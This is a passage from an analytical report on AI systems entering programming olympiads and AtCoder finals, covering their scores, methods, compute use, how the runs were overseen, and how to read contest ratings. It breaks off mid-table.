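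With two ducts, a contestant can find this mixture from one equation, but a large network has too many possible mixtures to compare directly. Gemini's program instead gave each reservoir a priority, which sets how much its filling counts. In the example, the two priorities add up to 1, and each duct's score is the average of its two filling speeds, weighted by these priorities.

| Priority of A | Priority of B | Score, first duct | Score, second duct | Better score |
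|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 6.4 |

Once the priorities are fixed, a mixture can't score higher than the better of the two ducts, so the program only has to pick the best duct at each junction. It can do this with dynamic programming, working backwards from the reservoirs and reusing the results it has already computed.

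Each better score in the last column is also an upper limit on how fast the slower reservoir can fill, because a weighted average of two speeds is never below the lower one. With priorities of 0.6 and 0.4, the limit is 4.6% a minute, so no setting can fill both reservoirs faster than that. The minimax theorem from game theory guarantees that some setting reaches the lowest of these limits, and here the 40/60 mixture does.

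The program must still find the priorities that give the lowest limit. As the priority of A rises from 0 to 1, the limit first falls and then rises, so a ternary search can find the minimum. It computes the limit at one third and two thirds of the range, discards the outer third next to the higher value, and repeats. Fifty rounds shrink the range to less than two billionths of its original width. With three reservoirs there are two priorities to choose, so the program runs a complete search for one priority at every value it tries for the other. Lin and Cheng call these nested ternary searches.

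Contestants at this level know dynamic programming and ternary search. The hard part is seeing that priorities turn a choice among infinitely many options into a series of simple choices. This fits the finding by Zheng's medallists that models do best where they can combine standard techniques. One commenter on the Codeforces post suspected that ICPC problems in general suit AI systems.

Only four of the 139 human teams submitted a program for C, once each, and St. Petersburg didn't submit one, so the scoreboard doesn't show that C was beyond the human teams. A team with one computer and five hours has to leave some problems for last, and an unfinished solution earns no credit at the ICPC. C was clearly hard to solve within the contest, but the judges had solved it beforehand.

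### First place at the 2026 IOI

NVIDIA's entry at the 2026 IOI was Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, a model with 550 billion parameters. It used the GenCorrect procedure to choose and improve its submissions, and scored 535.4 points. The best contestant scored 498.27, and the gold threshold was 361.12. Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set.

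NVIDIA's 2026 score is almost the same as the 533.29 that put OpenAI's system in sixth place in 2025. But the 2026 problems were probably harder, since the top human score fell by 93 points and the gold threshold by 77. The gap to the best human is a fairer comparison, though it depends partly on how well one student did over two days. OpenAI's system finished 58 points behind the best human in 2025, and NVIDIA's finished 37 points ahead in 2026.

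NVIDIA's tests on older problems also show how much a model's standing against the best human depends on the year. An earlier version of Ultra-CC averaged 502.0 on the 2025 problems, more than the best human scored in 2026 but 89 points less than Liu's winning total in 2025. Before the 2026 contest, the team trained the model again on solutions from GLM-5.2, which had done better on the 2025 problems than the previous teacher model. The later version might therefore have come closer to Liu's score.

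The team's five later runs with the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72, with scores ranging from 495.0, about three points below the best human, to 545.8. With that average and range, at most one other run can have fallen short, so at least three of the five beat the top contestant. The live result was therefore not just a lucky run, but the system wouldn't win every time.

### What "gold-medal level" means

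Developers describe all these results as gold-medal level, meaning that the score would have earned a human contestant a gold medal. However, the two contests award medals very differently. The table combines figures from the IOI and ICPC records for 2025.

| | IOI 2025 | ICPC World Finals 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 330 students | 139 teams |
| Gold medals | 28 (8.5%) | 4 (2.9%) |
| Medals of any kind | 165 (50%) | 12 (8.6%) |

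An ICPC medal of any kind is about as rare among the finalists as a gold medal is among IOI contestants. Both groups have already come through tough selection. The ICPC season involved nearly 3,000 universities, and the IOI averaged about four students per country.

The IOI gold threshold depends on how contestants do that year, so a score of 400 would have earned gold in 2026 but only silver in 2025. Gold also covers a wide range of scores, which in 2025 ran from 438.30 to Liu's 591.23. Wizwand ranks GenCluster's 446.75 26th and OpenAI's 533.29 sixth, though both count as gold-medal level. The term "gold-medal level" alone therefore doesn't show whether a system came close to the best contestants.

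Teams that solve the same number of problems at the ICPC can win different medals. Of the fourteen teams that solved nine problems in 2025, one won gold, four won silver, four won bronze and five won no medal. In *Comments on World Finals Baku's Problemset*, the Codeforces user chenjb (2025) complained that the team in fourth place had solved no more problems than the team in seventeenth. Time broke the tie, and Tsinghua University took the last gold with 865 minutes, 22 fewer than Peking University in fifth place. Tsinghua would have lost the gold if it had made two more rejected submissions on problems it solved.

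This weakens some claims about ICPC gold. Ficek and colleagues use nine solved problems as the gold threshold for their models, because the fourth-placed team solved nine. But GenCorrect submits ten programs per round, so a problem it solves only in the second round has already had ten rejections, which add 200 penalty minutes. A system that solved nine problems this way could easily finish outside the medals. This doesn't affect the results of Gemini and OpenAI's system, since every team that solved at least ten problems won gold.

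### Who oversaw the runs?

None of the AI systems appeared in the human rankings. The organizers' involvement varied, and in each case the developer is the main source for what happened.

| Run | How the system took part | What supports the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, IOI 2025 | Online track, with the contestants' time and submission limits | OpenAI's statement of its rank |
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | On-site AI track, submitting to the official local judge | OpenAI's statement and an ICPC page on the result |
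| Gemini, ICPC 2025 | Remotely, with guidance from the organizers | ICPC's confirmation that it accepted the solutions |
| NVIDIA, IOI 2026 | Unofficially, during the contest and on the same submission platform | NVIDIA's own report |

OpenAI had the closest official involvement at the ICPC. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*, it said the judge assessed its programs "identically and concurrently" with those of the teams. A Codeforces user quoted the ICPC's page on the result as describing a success "under ICPC oversight" and asked what that oversight had involved. Another user quoted a passage saying that the OpenAI team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", so its working conditions differed from those of the contestants.

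According to Google, the ICPC organizers confirmed that Gemini's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not review the system, the process or the underlying model. NVIDIA had no official supervision, so the only evidence that it followed the contestants' rules is its own report.

Correctness is the easiest part of these claims to verify. OpenAI and Google have both published their ICPC solutions, so anyone who has the official tests can check the programs against them. An official judge also records the arrival time of any program it receives during the contest. But nobody can tell from the finished programs how many others the system wrote, or whether a person helped to choose between them. Only an observer with access to the system during the run could check that.

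## What happened when AI systems met the AtCoder finalists?

AtCoder held exhibition matches between OpenAI's systems and its human finalists in July 2025 and July 2026. AtCoder set the problems and ran the judge, so outsiders depend less on the developer's word than they do for the olympiad results. But OpenAI sponsored the finals in both years.

In 2025 OpenAI entered only the heuristic division, where its system came second. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough for the algorithm division. A year later, OpenAI's system won both divisions.

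### The robot problem

The 2025 heuristic final had one problem, *Group Commands and Wall Planning*. It places 10 to 100 robots on a 30-by-30 grid and assigns each a destination. The program must get every robot to its destination with as few commands as possible. Before the first move, it may add walls between cells and divide the robots into groups. Each command then moves one robot or a whole group one cell in a given direction, except that a robot blocked by a wall or another robot stays where it is.

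A well-placed wall can save commands. Suppose robots A, B and C start in the left column, each in its own row. A and B must move eight cells to the right, and C must move three.

| Plan | Commands |
|---|---|
| Move each robot separately | 8 + 8 + 3 = 19 |
| Put A and B in one group and move C separately | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Put all three in one group, with a wall just beyond C's destination | 8 |

In the last plan, the wall stops C while the same commands carry A and B further. With a hundred robots heading in different directions, a wall that helps one robot may block another. The grid has 1,740 places for a wall, which allows more than 10^500 layouts, too many for any program to try, and the program must also choose the groups.

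Contestants submit a program, and AtCoder runs it on many randomly generated grids, with a limit of two seconds for each. The program's absolute score on a grid is the number of commands it used, plus 100 for every cell by which a robot misses its destination. Lower is better. AtCoder then compares this with the best absolute score that any contestant achieved on the same grid:

$$\text{relative score} = 10^9 \times \frac{\text{best absolute score}}{\text{own absolute score}}$$

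If three programs need 180, 200 and 240 commands, they earn 1,000 million, 900 million and 750 million points. If another contestant then submits a program that needs only 150, those scores fall to about 833 million, 750 million and 625 million, although the three programs haven't changed.

AtCoder added up these scores across 50 grids for the provisional ranking and across 2,000 for the final one. The highest possible final score was therefore two trillion points, which required the best answer on every grid.

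### Improving an answer by simulated annealing

A common method in these contests is simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of hot metal. The program starts with any valid plan, makes a small random change, and checks the new score. It always keeps a change that improves the score. It sometimes keeps one that makes the score worse, with probability

$$P = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where Δ is the increase in the score and *T* is a setting called the temperature, which the program lowers as it runs.

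Suppose the current plan for the robots needs 120 commands. Moving one wall raises this to 125, but then putting one robot in a different group lowers it to 112. A program that accepts only improvements would reject the first step and never reach the better plan. Simulated annealing may accept that step, depending on the temperature.

| Temperature | Chance of accepting 5 extra commands | Chance of accepting 20 extra commands |
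|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78% | 37% |
| 5 | 37% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.7% | practically zero |

At high temperatures, the program moves freely between very different plans. As the temperature falls, it settles on one and improves the details.

The contestant has to decide which kinds of change the program may try, and make each check as fast as possible. If a check takes ten microseconds, the program can try about 200,000 changes in two seconds. Halving the time per check doubles that number. Much of the work in a heuristic contest is therefore making small improvements that the contestant can test and measure, which suits a system that writes code quickly.

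### Ten hours in July 2025

The match began at 9 a.m. on 16 July 2025 and lasted 600 minutes, according to AtCoder. All contestants used identical hardware provided by AtCoder, as heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports, and had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. OpenAI didn't name its model but described it as comparable to o3. The model worked without human help throughout.

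The system started strongly and led for most of the contest. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that it briefly lost the lead and caught up again, before Dębiak, who once worked at OpenAI and competes as "Psyho", overtook it at the last moment. He had slept little during three days of contests and called himself "completely exhausted" afterwards.

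GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 points for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI's system, so Dębiak led by about 9.5%. These totals must come from the 2,000 final grids, because the 50 provisional grids offered at most 50 billion points.

Dębiak earned an average of 90.6% of the available points per grid, and OpenAI's system earned 82.7%. Dębiak's winning program was well short of the best answer on many grids. If both programs brought every robot to its destination within the time limit, OpenAI's used roughly 9.5% more commands on average.

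Yoichi Iwata, who runs AtCoder's heuristic contests, said that the system was faster at raw optimization but "fell short of human creativity", according to ITC.ua's *Humans are still better*. In the robot problem, raw optimization would include speeding up the checks and tuning the temperature, while creativity might mean finding a new way to use walls and groups together. The Japanese company Sakana AI found a similar pattern in its own system that year and described it in more detail than Iwata did.

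### Sakana AI's agent in open contests

Sakana AI and AtCoder built a benchmark from 40 past heuristic contests. *ALE-Bench*, by Imajuku, Horie and colleagues including Iwata, presents it as a test of "long-horizon" work. An AI system can run its programs, view the results and revise its code, as a contestant would, and the benchmark then calculates the rank the system would have earned.

One problem asks the program to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and find a short route that serves them. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* puts the number of possible combinations at roughly 10^200.

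Sakana AI gave several leading models four hours to keep revising their programs, and they performed at about the level of the median human contestant. Sakana's own system, ALE-Agent, reached the top 6.8%. It prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with descriptions of common techniques and generated many different programs in parallel.

ALE-Agent also entered live contests with AtCoder's permission. It came 154th in AHC046 and 21st among more than 1,000 people in the next contest, AHC047, on 18 May 2025. In AHC047 it sped up its checks by estimating the score with a Poisson distribution instead of calculating it exactly. It also gave its simulated annealing a wider range of changes to try, which raised it from 82nd place to 21st.

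Sakana AI attributes much of this to speed. In a four-hour contest, a person might revise a program a dozen times, while an AI system can make about 100 revisions and ALE-Agent can generate hundreds or thousands of candidates. But the agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, exceeded the time limit because it misjudged how slow its code was, or kept refining parts that hardly affected the score. It did worse in two-week contests and on problems that didn't suit simulated annealing. It also had trouble using observations of a program's behavior to design a method.

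Dębiak's late comeback fits this account, since a person with ten hours has more time to find a better approach. But one match isn't enough to establish that, and OpenAI's system may have had different weaknesses.

### First among 804 people

ALE-Agent won a contest for the first time on 14 December 2025, finishing ahead of 804 human contestants in AHC058. Sakana AI calls this the first known win by an AI agent in a major optimization contest held in real time.

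The problem involved machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. A program had to plan which machines to upgrade over 500 steps. A simplified version shows why this is difficult. Suppose one machine makes an apple every turn, and a factory with the same price builds one such machine every turn. Each new machine starts making apples on the next turn.

| Turns completed | Apples from one machine | Apples from one factory |
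|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 500 | 500 | 124,750 |

A greedy program, which always takes the option that looks best at the moment, would buy the machine if it looked only one or two turns ahead. ALE-Agent's program corrected for this with a rule named "Virtual Power", which gave machines a value before they started working.

The setters expected contestants to find a good overall plan first and then refine it by simulated annealing. Small changes can't easily turn one plan into another. If a plan invests in the wrong line of machines, switching a single purchase weakens that line without building up the better one enough to compensate, so the change looks like a mistake.

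ALE-Agent's program got around this with three kinds of large change, each using a greedy method to rebuild a big part of the plan at once. Iwata thought these gave the agent its advantage. The runner-up, yosupo, also used large changes, but ALE-Agent's were more varied.

The agent made its first submission two hours into the four-hour contest and immediately took first place in the provisional ranking. It then traded places with yosupo, retook the lead about half an hour later and kept it.

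ALE-Agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 a minute in all during the contest. The run cost around $1,300, mostly in model fees. Sakana AI hasn't established which parts of the system accounted for its performance. It suspects that the number of calls, the techniques described in the prompts and the agent's summaries of lessons from earlier attempts all helped.

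Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because it seemed to require insight from experiments, and the result stunned him. When he read the agent's logs, he didn't find the insight he had in mind, and he thought people were still better at the greedy part. The agent had won with an annealing method he hadn't anticipated, after trying a vast number of variations. His reading suggests that the agent still had trouble learning from experiments, a weakness Sakana AI had described after AHC047, but made up for it in other ways.

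Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2592 for ALE-Agent across all the agent's contests, which would place it 66th among active AtCoder users. Its win alone therefore doesn't show that it is better than the best human contestants.

### The 2026 heuristic final

AtCoder spread the 2026 heuristic final over two days and accepted no submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. It also offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen, on top of the first prize, to anyone who finished first and beat the AI.

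According to Understanding AI, the organizers chose a problem designed to help humans succeed. OpenAI's system won anyway, and Dębiak wrote that it had "completely demolished human competitors".

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems have an advantage only in short contests. The finalists had much longer than in 2025, and a problem that reportedly suited them better, yet the system went from a narrow defeat to a clear win. The result doesn't show how the system would do in the even longer two-week contests, where ALE-Agent had struggled.

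The size of the win is hard to measure. Scores from the two finals aren't comparable because the problems were different, and a gap in points doesn't show how much work it would take to close. In the robot problem, a contestant might have gained 10% from an hour spent on one new idea or from a week of tuning. This is why Dębiak estimated the margin in days of human work and was so cautious about the estimate.

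### Five problems in seven hours

The 2026 algorithm final took place the next day and lasted seven hours, with two problems worth 2,500 points each. The 2025 algorithm final lasted five hours, and its hardest problem was worth 2,000 points, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025).

OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored the maximum 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300. The table combines AtCoder's point values with The Decoder's account of the match.

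| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved early | solved |
| B | 900 | solved early | solved |
| C | 1,500 | solved early | nobody solved it |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about three hours | solved by the runner-up |
| E | 2,500 | solved later | nobody solved it |

The runner-up's 4,300 points could only have come from solving A, B and one of the two hardest problems, D and E. No human solved E, so the runner-up must have solved D. The system's lead therefore came entirely from C and E. Even if the twelve finalists had pooled their solutions, they would have had only 4,300 points.

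The runner-up, "tour1st", is a different person from the top qualifier, "tourist". AtCoder (2026) lists tour1st's rating as 3381 and records a modest goal for the final, "Reach Top 11".

A finalist solved D but nobody solved C, which is surprising because C was worth 1,000 points less. The setter may have misjudged which was harder, or the finalists may have spent their time on other problems, since several hours of work on D would leave little time for C. As with Problem C at the 2025 ICPC finals, nobody solving it in time doesn't mean that nobody there could have solved it.

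The system also struggled with D and E. Two hours into the contest, it had solved neither despite several attempts, although no human had yet solved more than one problem. The failed attempts didn't affect its final place, because time penalties only break ties. Dębiak, who followed the match on X, explained that AtCoder's finals favor problems that take a lot of thought but relatively little code. He considered D and E unusually hard even by that standard. When the system eventually solved D, he took this as a sign that AI was past the stage of solving a problem either quickly or not at all.

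Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, discussed the system during AtCoder's livestream. He compared its model to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and said the system had no internet access. OpenAI had added only the small harness that increases the computation spent on each problem.

Minaiev had expected the system to solve every problem, but he said D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved every problem in under an hour. Those results may overstate its ability, because solutions to old problems could have been in the model's training data. The earlier contests had also become too easy to measure the system's progress, so problems as hard as D and E are useful for that.

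Minaiev said that OpenAI's systems couldn't have solved most of the problems in the final six months earlier. Problem E was still unsolved when he left the livestream, and the system solved it shortly afterwards.

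## Do humans and AI systems compete on equal terms?

OpenAI said its system competed under the same conditions as the students at the 2025 ICPC finals, with the same problem sheets and the same five hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. NVIDIA also claimed equal limits for its run at the 2026 IOI. Neither company claimed equal hardware, and the same limit can restrict one side much more than the other.

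### Number of attempts

The 2024 IOI is the best case for studying this question because OpenAI published scores for one model under several submission limits. The table shows these scores, taken from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. The gold threshold was about 360 points out of 600.

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | at random | 156 on average |
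| o1-ioi | 50 | selection procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | up to 10,000 | no selection | 362.14 |
| o3, later version | 50 | the longest-computed of 1,024 | 395.64 |

Only the score of 213 comes from the live contest, where it put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile. Selection accounts for the 57-point difference between 156 and 213, because the model and the number of submissions were the same.

The score of 362.14 shows what o1-ioi could write when it didn't have to work out which of its programs were right. Raising the submission limit took the same model from an average contestant's score to a gold medallist's. But nobody could make 10,000 submissions in a real contest. At one a minute, the rate in the IOI (2025) contest rules, they would take almost seven days.

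The limit of 50 submissions per problem mainly restricts AI systems. A human contestant who finished a program every ten minutes would write only 30 in a five-hour session, across all three problems.

The limit on submissions still restricts newer AI systems. An early version of NVIDIA's Ultra-CC averaged 343.9 points on the 2025 problems when it wrote up to 200 programs per problem and submitted ten. Ficek and colleagues found that it would have scored 505 if all 200 had counted.

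o3's 395.64 shows that a later system could pass the gold threshold within the human limit. It doesn't isolate the effect of a better model, because OpenAI also changed the training data, the prompts and the selection method. However, o3 wrote fewer programs than o1-ioi and used a simpler way of choosing among them, so most of the improvement probably came from the model.

OpenAI ran o3 after the contest. The model's training data ended before the contest began, and OpenAI searched for leaked problems. But a live entrant gets only one try, while a developer working afterwards can repeat a run or change the method. OpenAI reports a single score for o3, with no range across repeated runs.

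### Feedback

The IOI judge returns the same information to everyone, but AI systems differ in how much of it they use. o1-ioi used the results of earlier submissions to guide later ones, but OpenAI chose o3's programs by a rule that didn't use the results. A student who submitted 50 programs without looking at the results would give up a lot of help. NVIDIA's GenCorrect, which shows the model its earlier scores, is closer to how people work.

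The rules also forbid contestants from using feedback to extract the hidden tests and then writing a program that works mainly on those tests. Organisers can check this for official contestants, but for an unsupervised run, somebody would have to read up to 300 submitted programs.

Contestants can ask the organisers yes-or-no questions about a problem and hear corrections, information that a remote system may lack. On the first day of the 2025 IOI, the organisers announced that two examples were in the wrong order, according to IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025).

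### Clock time

A five-hour limit restricts people more than AI systems, because people have to type their code. Qiwen Xu, a gold medallist from China at the 2026 IOI, said that he and other contestants spent more than two of the five hours turning their solutions into code, according to Euronews' *From code to reasoning* (2026). Writing out the program is a small part of a model's work. In NVIDIA's tests, the model later used at the 2026 IOI produced about 84,000 tokens per attempt, most of them reasoning.

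Typing slows teams down even more at the ICPC, because a team that has worked out three solutions has only one computer to enter them on. The Gemini agents that Lin and Cheng describe don't have to take turns at a keyboard.

The clock limits AI systems too, which is why NVIDIA traded some of its model's accuracy for speed.

Start times can also differ. At the 2025 IOI, companies taking part remotely started an hour after the students, according to the committee minutes (IOI, 2025). A later start doesn't necessarily change how much time they have, but the contest's public scoreboard could have shown them which problems people were finding easy. Nothing suggests that any company used it this way. The organisers took this risk seriously for students, and reported a potential leak when a contestant saw the scoreboard on a sponsor's screen on the way to the toilet.

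### Parallel work and hardware

An IOI contestant may use only one workstation and can be disqualified for contacting any machine other than the contest system, even just to check whether it responds. NVIDIA's system used up to 760 GB300 data-centre graphics processors (GPUs).

An AI system's hardware lets it write and compare many more programs before it submits any. The hardware doesn't help a slow program pass, because the judge runs everyone's submissions on the contest's own machines.

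Two rough calculations show how much computing this took. The first assumes that all 760 GPUs were busy throughout the ten contest hours:

$$760 \times 10 = 7{,}600 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

This is an upper limit because 760 was the peak number. One GPU would need about 317 days to do the same work.

The second calculation starts from the programs themselves. Four rounds of 200 programs per problem and a last round of 1,000 make 1,800 per problem, or 10,800 for all six. In NVIDIA's tests, each attempt averaged 84,244 tokens, and each GPU produced 736.8 tokens a second:

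$$\frac{10{,}800 \times 84{,}244}{736.8} \approx 1.23 \text{ million seconds} \approx 343 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

On one GPU, this would take about 14 days. The real figure was probably higher than 343 because the calculation leaves out idle time and the work of generating test inputs and ranking programs. Also, a round can't end until the system has finished its programs. But the system may have written fewer programs for problems it solved early.

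Each contestant works alone on one workstation for ten hours. Averaged over the same ten hours, NVIDIA's system used somewhere between about 34 and 760 GPUs. A GPU-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of human thought, so this doesn't necessarily mean the system did 34 or 760 times as much work.

Contestants also may not communicate with each other, whereas GenCorrect passes some earlier programs back to the model. The human equivalent would be 200 students in a room who share their best attempts and submit them under one name.

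The comparison with 200 students is imperfect because the programs all come from the same model and tend to share its weaknesses. On the 2025 problems, the early version of Ultra-CC scored 304 with one program per problem, and counting the best results from 200 programs raised that score by only about two thirds.

### Internet access and human help

OpenAI, as quoted by Willison, and NVIDIA both say their systems had no internet access. Students can't use the internet or bring books or notes, so both sides rely on what they learned beforehand. A model may have learned from far more solved problems than any student could read, but contest rules have never limited how much a contestant can study.

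Human help is harder to rule out. The 2025 IOI committee drafted different terms for AI companies taking part on site and online. Staff could check on-site systems, so their developers were allowed to say that the systems had run with "no meaningful human interaction". Online entries relied on an "honour system", and their developers had to say that nobody had verified the absence of human help. The Decoder reported that OpenAI entered online, so its sixth place depends on the company's word that no person helped.

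The terms covered time, submissions and human interaction, but not hardware. They also did not define "meaningful" interaction. In the 2024 contest, for example, o1-ioi needed a separate version of each problem for every subtask. Preparing those versions by hand would be a form of human help, though much less than choosing which program to submit. The committee asked companies to report all human interaction in as much detail as possible so that it could write better rules.

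Even the number of AI entrants is unclear, because the committee minutes mention two remote companies and the assembly minutes mention four. AI companies also paid the IOI substantial sums to take part, under private sponsorship agreements, and OpenAI was one of the contest's new sponsors. These payments are a reason to want independent checks, though they don't show that anyone treated an entry leniently.

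Delegates later voted 32 to 1 in a straw poll for an AI competition, with a strong push to make it on-site only. The IOI's scientific committee also recommended accepting only on-site results, to prevent human intervention and leaks. If on-site systems had no outside connection, companies would also be limited to the hardware they brought with them. NVIDIA's unsupervised run in 2026 didn't meet that standard.

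### What the runs cost

Sakana AI said its winning AHC058 run cost about $1,300. The developers' main accounts of the runs below don't include a cost, and most include little information for estimating one.

| Run | Programs written | Hardware | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | 10,000 per subtask or per problem | not given | not given |
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | not given | not given | not given |
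| Gemini, ICPC 2025 | not given | not given | not given |
| NVIDIA, IOI 2026 | up to 1,800 per problem | up to 760 GPUs | not given |

The entry for o1-ioi is ambiguous because OpenAI's paper gives 10,000 programs per subtask in one place and 10,000 per problem in another. The total for the six problems is 60,000 programs if the figure is per problem, or 390,000 if it is per subtask and the 2024 problems had 39 subtasks, as the 2025 problems did.

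The number of programs isn't a reliable guide to cost. o3 wrote about 6,100 programs for the same six problems, but a program that follows a long chain of reasoning can cost much more to produce than one that follows a short chain. Without knowing the length of the reasoning or the hardware used, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which run cost less.

NVIDIA's figures allow a rough estimate of what the live run cost. At an illustrative $5 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $1,700 by the lower calculation and at most $38,000 by the higher one. Neither figure includes training, just as the contest doesn't count the students' years of preparation. NVIDIA fine-tuned its large model on 128 GPUs and says it couldn't afford reinforcement learning at that size.

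### Should the resources be equal?

Some people may feel that equal limits on time and submissions are enough. A company with a hard problem can run an AI system on as much hardware as it is willing to pay for, so a test on a single workstation would underestimate what the system can do in practice. Human contestants don't have equal resources either, because countries differ in how well they train their students. In 2025, the IOI's president proposed a camp for coaches from countries that had won no medals or no gold medals.

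Even a result that relies on brute force can show what will soon be possible with less computation. o1-ioi needed up to 10,000 submissions per problem to pass the gold threshold, and o3 then passed it with 50.

The opposing argument is that contests try to measure skill, so they keep conditions the same for everyone competing. When the IOI committee found in 2025 that half the desks were a different size from the rest, it asked for contestants to swap desks between the two days, though the organisers decided that this was too risky. By the same standard, the use of 760 GPUs matters too. If a country entered 200 students as one contestant and won, people would credit the group without concluding that any member was the best programmer in the world.

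A contest with equal limits on time and submissions is enough to show that a system, with all its hardware, can outscore the best contestant by a deadline. Ficek and colleagues claim only this for their own result. A developer who claims that the model is more skilled than the contestant, or solves problems more efficiently, would have to take into account the resources the model used.

Making the resources equal is difficult, however, because the result depends on which resource is measured. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses about 0.2 kilowatt-hours in ten hours. A GPU that draws one kilowatt would use that much energy in 12 minutes, which is enough for about six programs at the speed NVIDIA measured, or one per problem. If the budget is money instead, and the contestant's time is worth $100 an hour, ten hours would be worth $1,000. At $5 per GPU-hour, that would pay for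 about 6,300 programs.

On the 2025 problems, the early version of Ultra-CC scored 304 points with one program per problem, below the gold threshold of 438.3. It averaged 502 with five rounds of GenCorrect, which generate up to 6,000 programs in all. The model would therefore miss gold if it had the same energy budget as a human contestant but win it if it had the same money budget, without counting the energy used by the contestant's computer.

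If the resources used by an AI system are published, readers can make whichever comparison they need without agreeing on one measure. Organisers can ask entrants for this information. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a separate contest, has a track for AI models with 50 submissions per problem. The rules in IOAI (2026) require entrants to declare the tools and resources each model used, including internet access, code execution and search tools. For a contest run, the most useful additions would be the number of programs written, the total GPU-hours and the price.

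## When does a top rating mean better than every human?

A system could have a higher rating than any human and still lose most of the contests that the best humans enter. The table lists the ten highest Codeforces ratings on 17 April 2026. The last column shows how often each person would finish ahead of a system rated 3800, as estimated with the Elo formula.

| Contestant | Rating | Chance of finishing ahead of the system |
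|---|---|---|
| Benq | 3792 | 49% |
| VivaciousAubergine | 3647 | 29% |
| Kevin114514 | 3603 | 24% |
| jiangly | 3583 | 22% |
| turmax | 3559 | 20% |
| tourist | 3541 | 18% |
| strapple | 3515 | 16% |
| ksun48 | 3461 | 12% |
| dXqwq | 3436 | 11% |
| Otomachi_Una | 3413 | 10% |

The chances add up to about 2.1, so on average the system would finish third against these ten people. Its chance of winning requires a further assumption, for example that each entrant's chance of coming first is proportional to 10 to the power of their rating divided by 400:

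$$P(A \text{ comes first})=\frac{10^{R_A/400}}{\sum_i 10^{R_i/400}}$$

The sum covers all entrants, including A. With only two entrants, the formula is the same as Elo's. Real contests may not follow it exactly, but it gives a rough idea of what a rating means. The system rated 3800 would win about 25% of contests against the ten. It would need a rating of about 3990 to win half of them, and about 4500 to win 95%.

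### Why top ratings are uncertain

Beating most opponents provides almost no evidence of exactly how strong a top contestant is. Someone rated 3800 should lose to someone rated 1900 about once in 56,000 rounds, so a win barely helps to distinguish a rating of 3800 from one of 3600 or 4200.

The information a result gives about a player's rating is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the player's chance of winning, so it is greatest when the opponents are equal. For a player rated 3800, one result against an opponent with the same rating gives as much information as about 14,000 results against opponents rated 1900.

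The same calculation gives a standard error for a rating estimated from one round. It is about 14 points for the contestant rated 1500 who faced 1,000 others in the earlier example, and about 140 for someone rated 3800 who faces the ten people in the table. Both figures are too low because they treat results against different opponents as independent, but a contestant who has a bad day loses to many people at once.

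Few problems separate the best contestants either. Zheng and colleagues say that more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve problems rated above 3000, and that even the strongest competitors sometimes fail to solve them during a contest. One such problem can change the order at the top. Warmingcium's *Congratulations* (2025) describes a round in January 2025 in which Benq, gamegame and tourist all passed jiangly within eleven minutes by solving the same problem.

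A contestant's results also vary widely between contests. An older list, *Some Statistics About CF Rating Changes*, includes a contestant who fell from 3048 to 2823 in one Division 1 round. Codeforces moves a rating at most about halfway towards the level of the latest result, so that contestant must have performed at least about 450 points below their rating.

### Current ratings, peaks and single contests

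In August 2024 tourist became the first person to reach a rating of 4000, as MikeMirzayanov announced in *Congratulations* (2024). At that rating, even second place can be worse than expected. Tourist later lost 11 points for finishing second and fell back below 4000, according to the forum post *Tourist is no longer Tourist*.

By April 2026 tourist's rating was 3541, and it fell to 3428 within weeks. Over the same weeks, turmax's rating fell from 3559 to 3378. A system rated 3500 would have ranked below both at the start and above both at the end, without any change in the system.

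A career peak tends to exaggerate a contestant's usual strength because it is the highest of many noisy values. If someone's skill stays at 3600 while their measured rating varies with a standard deviation of 80 points, the highest of 25 independent measurements would average about 3760. Successive ratings aren't independent, so the peak over 25 real rounds would be inflated by less.

Performance in a single contest is noisier than a rating, which averages over many contests. Comparing a system's best contest with a person's current rating therefore favors the system, while comparing the system's average with a person's career peak favors the person. The fairest comparison uses averages for both over the same period.

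Whether a rating is higher than every human's also depends on the date. A system rated 3800 would have been ahead of everyone in April 2026 but 200 points below tourist's level in 2024. The rating scale can drift, so this difference doesn't show whether the best humans were stronger in 2024.

### The rating of a contestant who always wins

Suppose a system beats a rival rated 3800 in all ten of their contests. The table shows how probable this record is for several possible ratings of the system.

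| Proposed rating of the system | Chance of ten wins out of ten |
|---|---|
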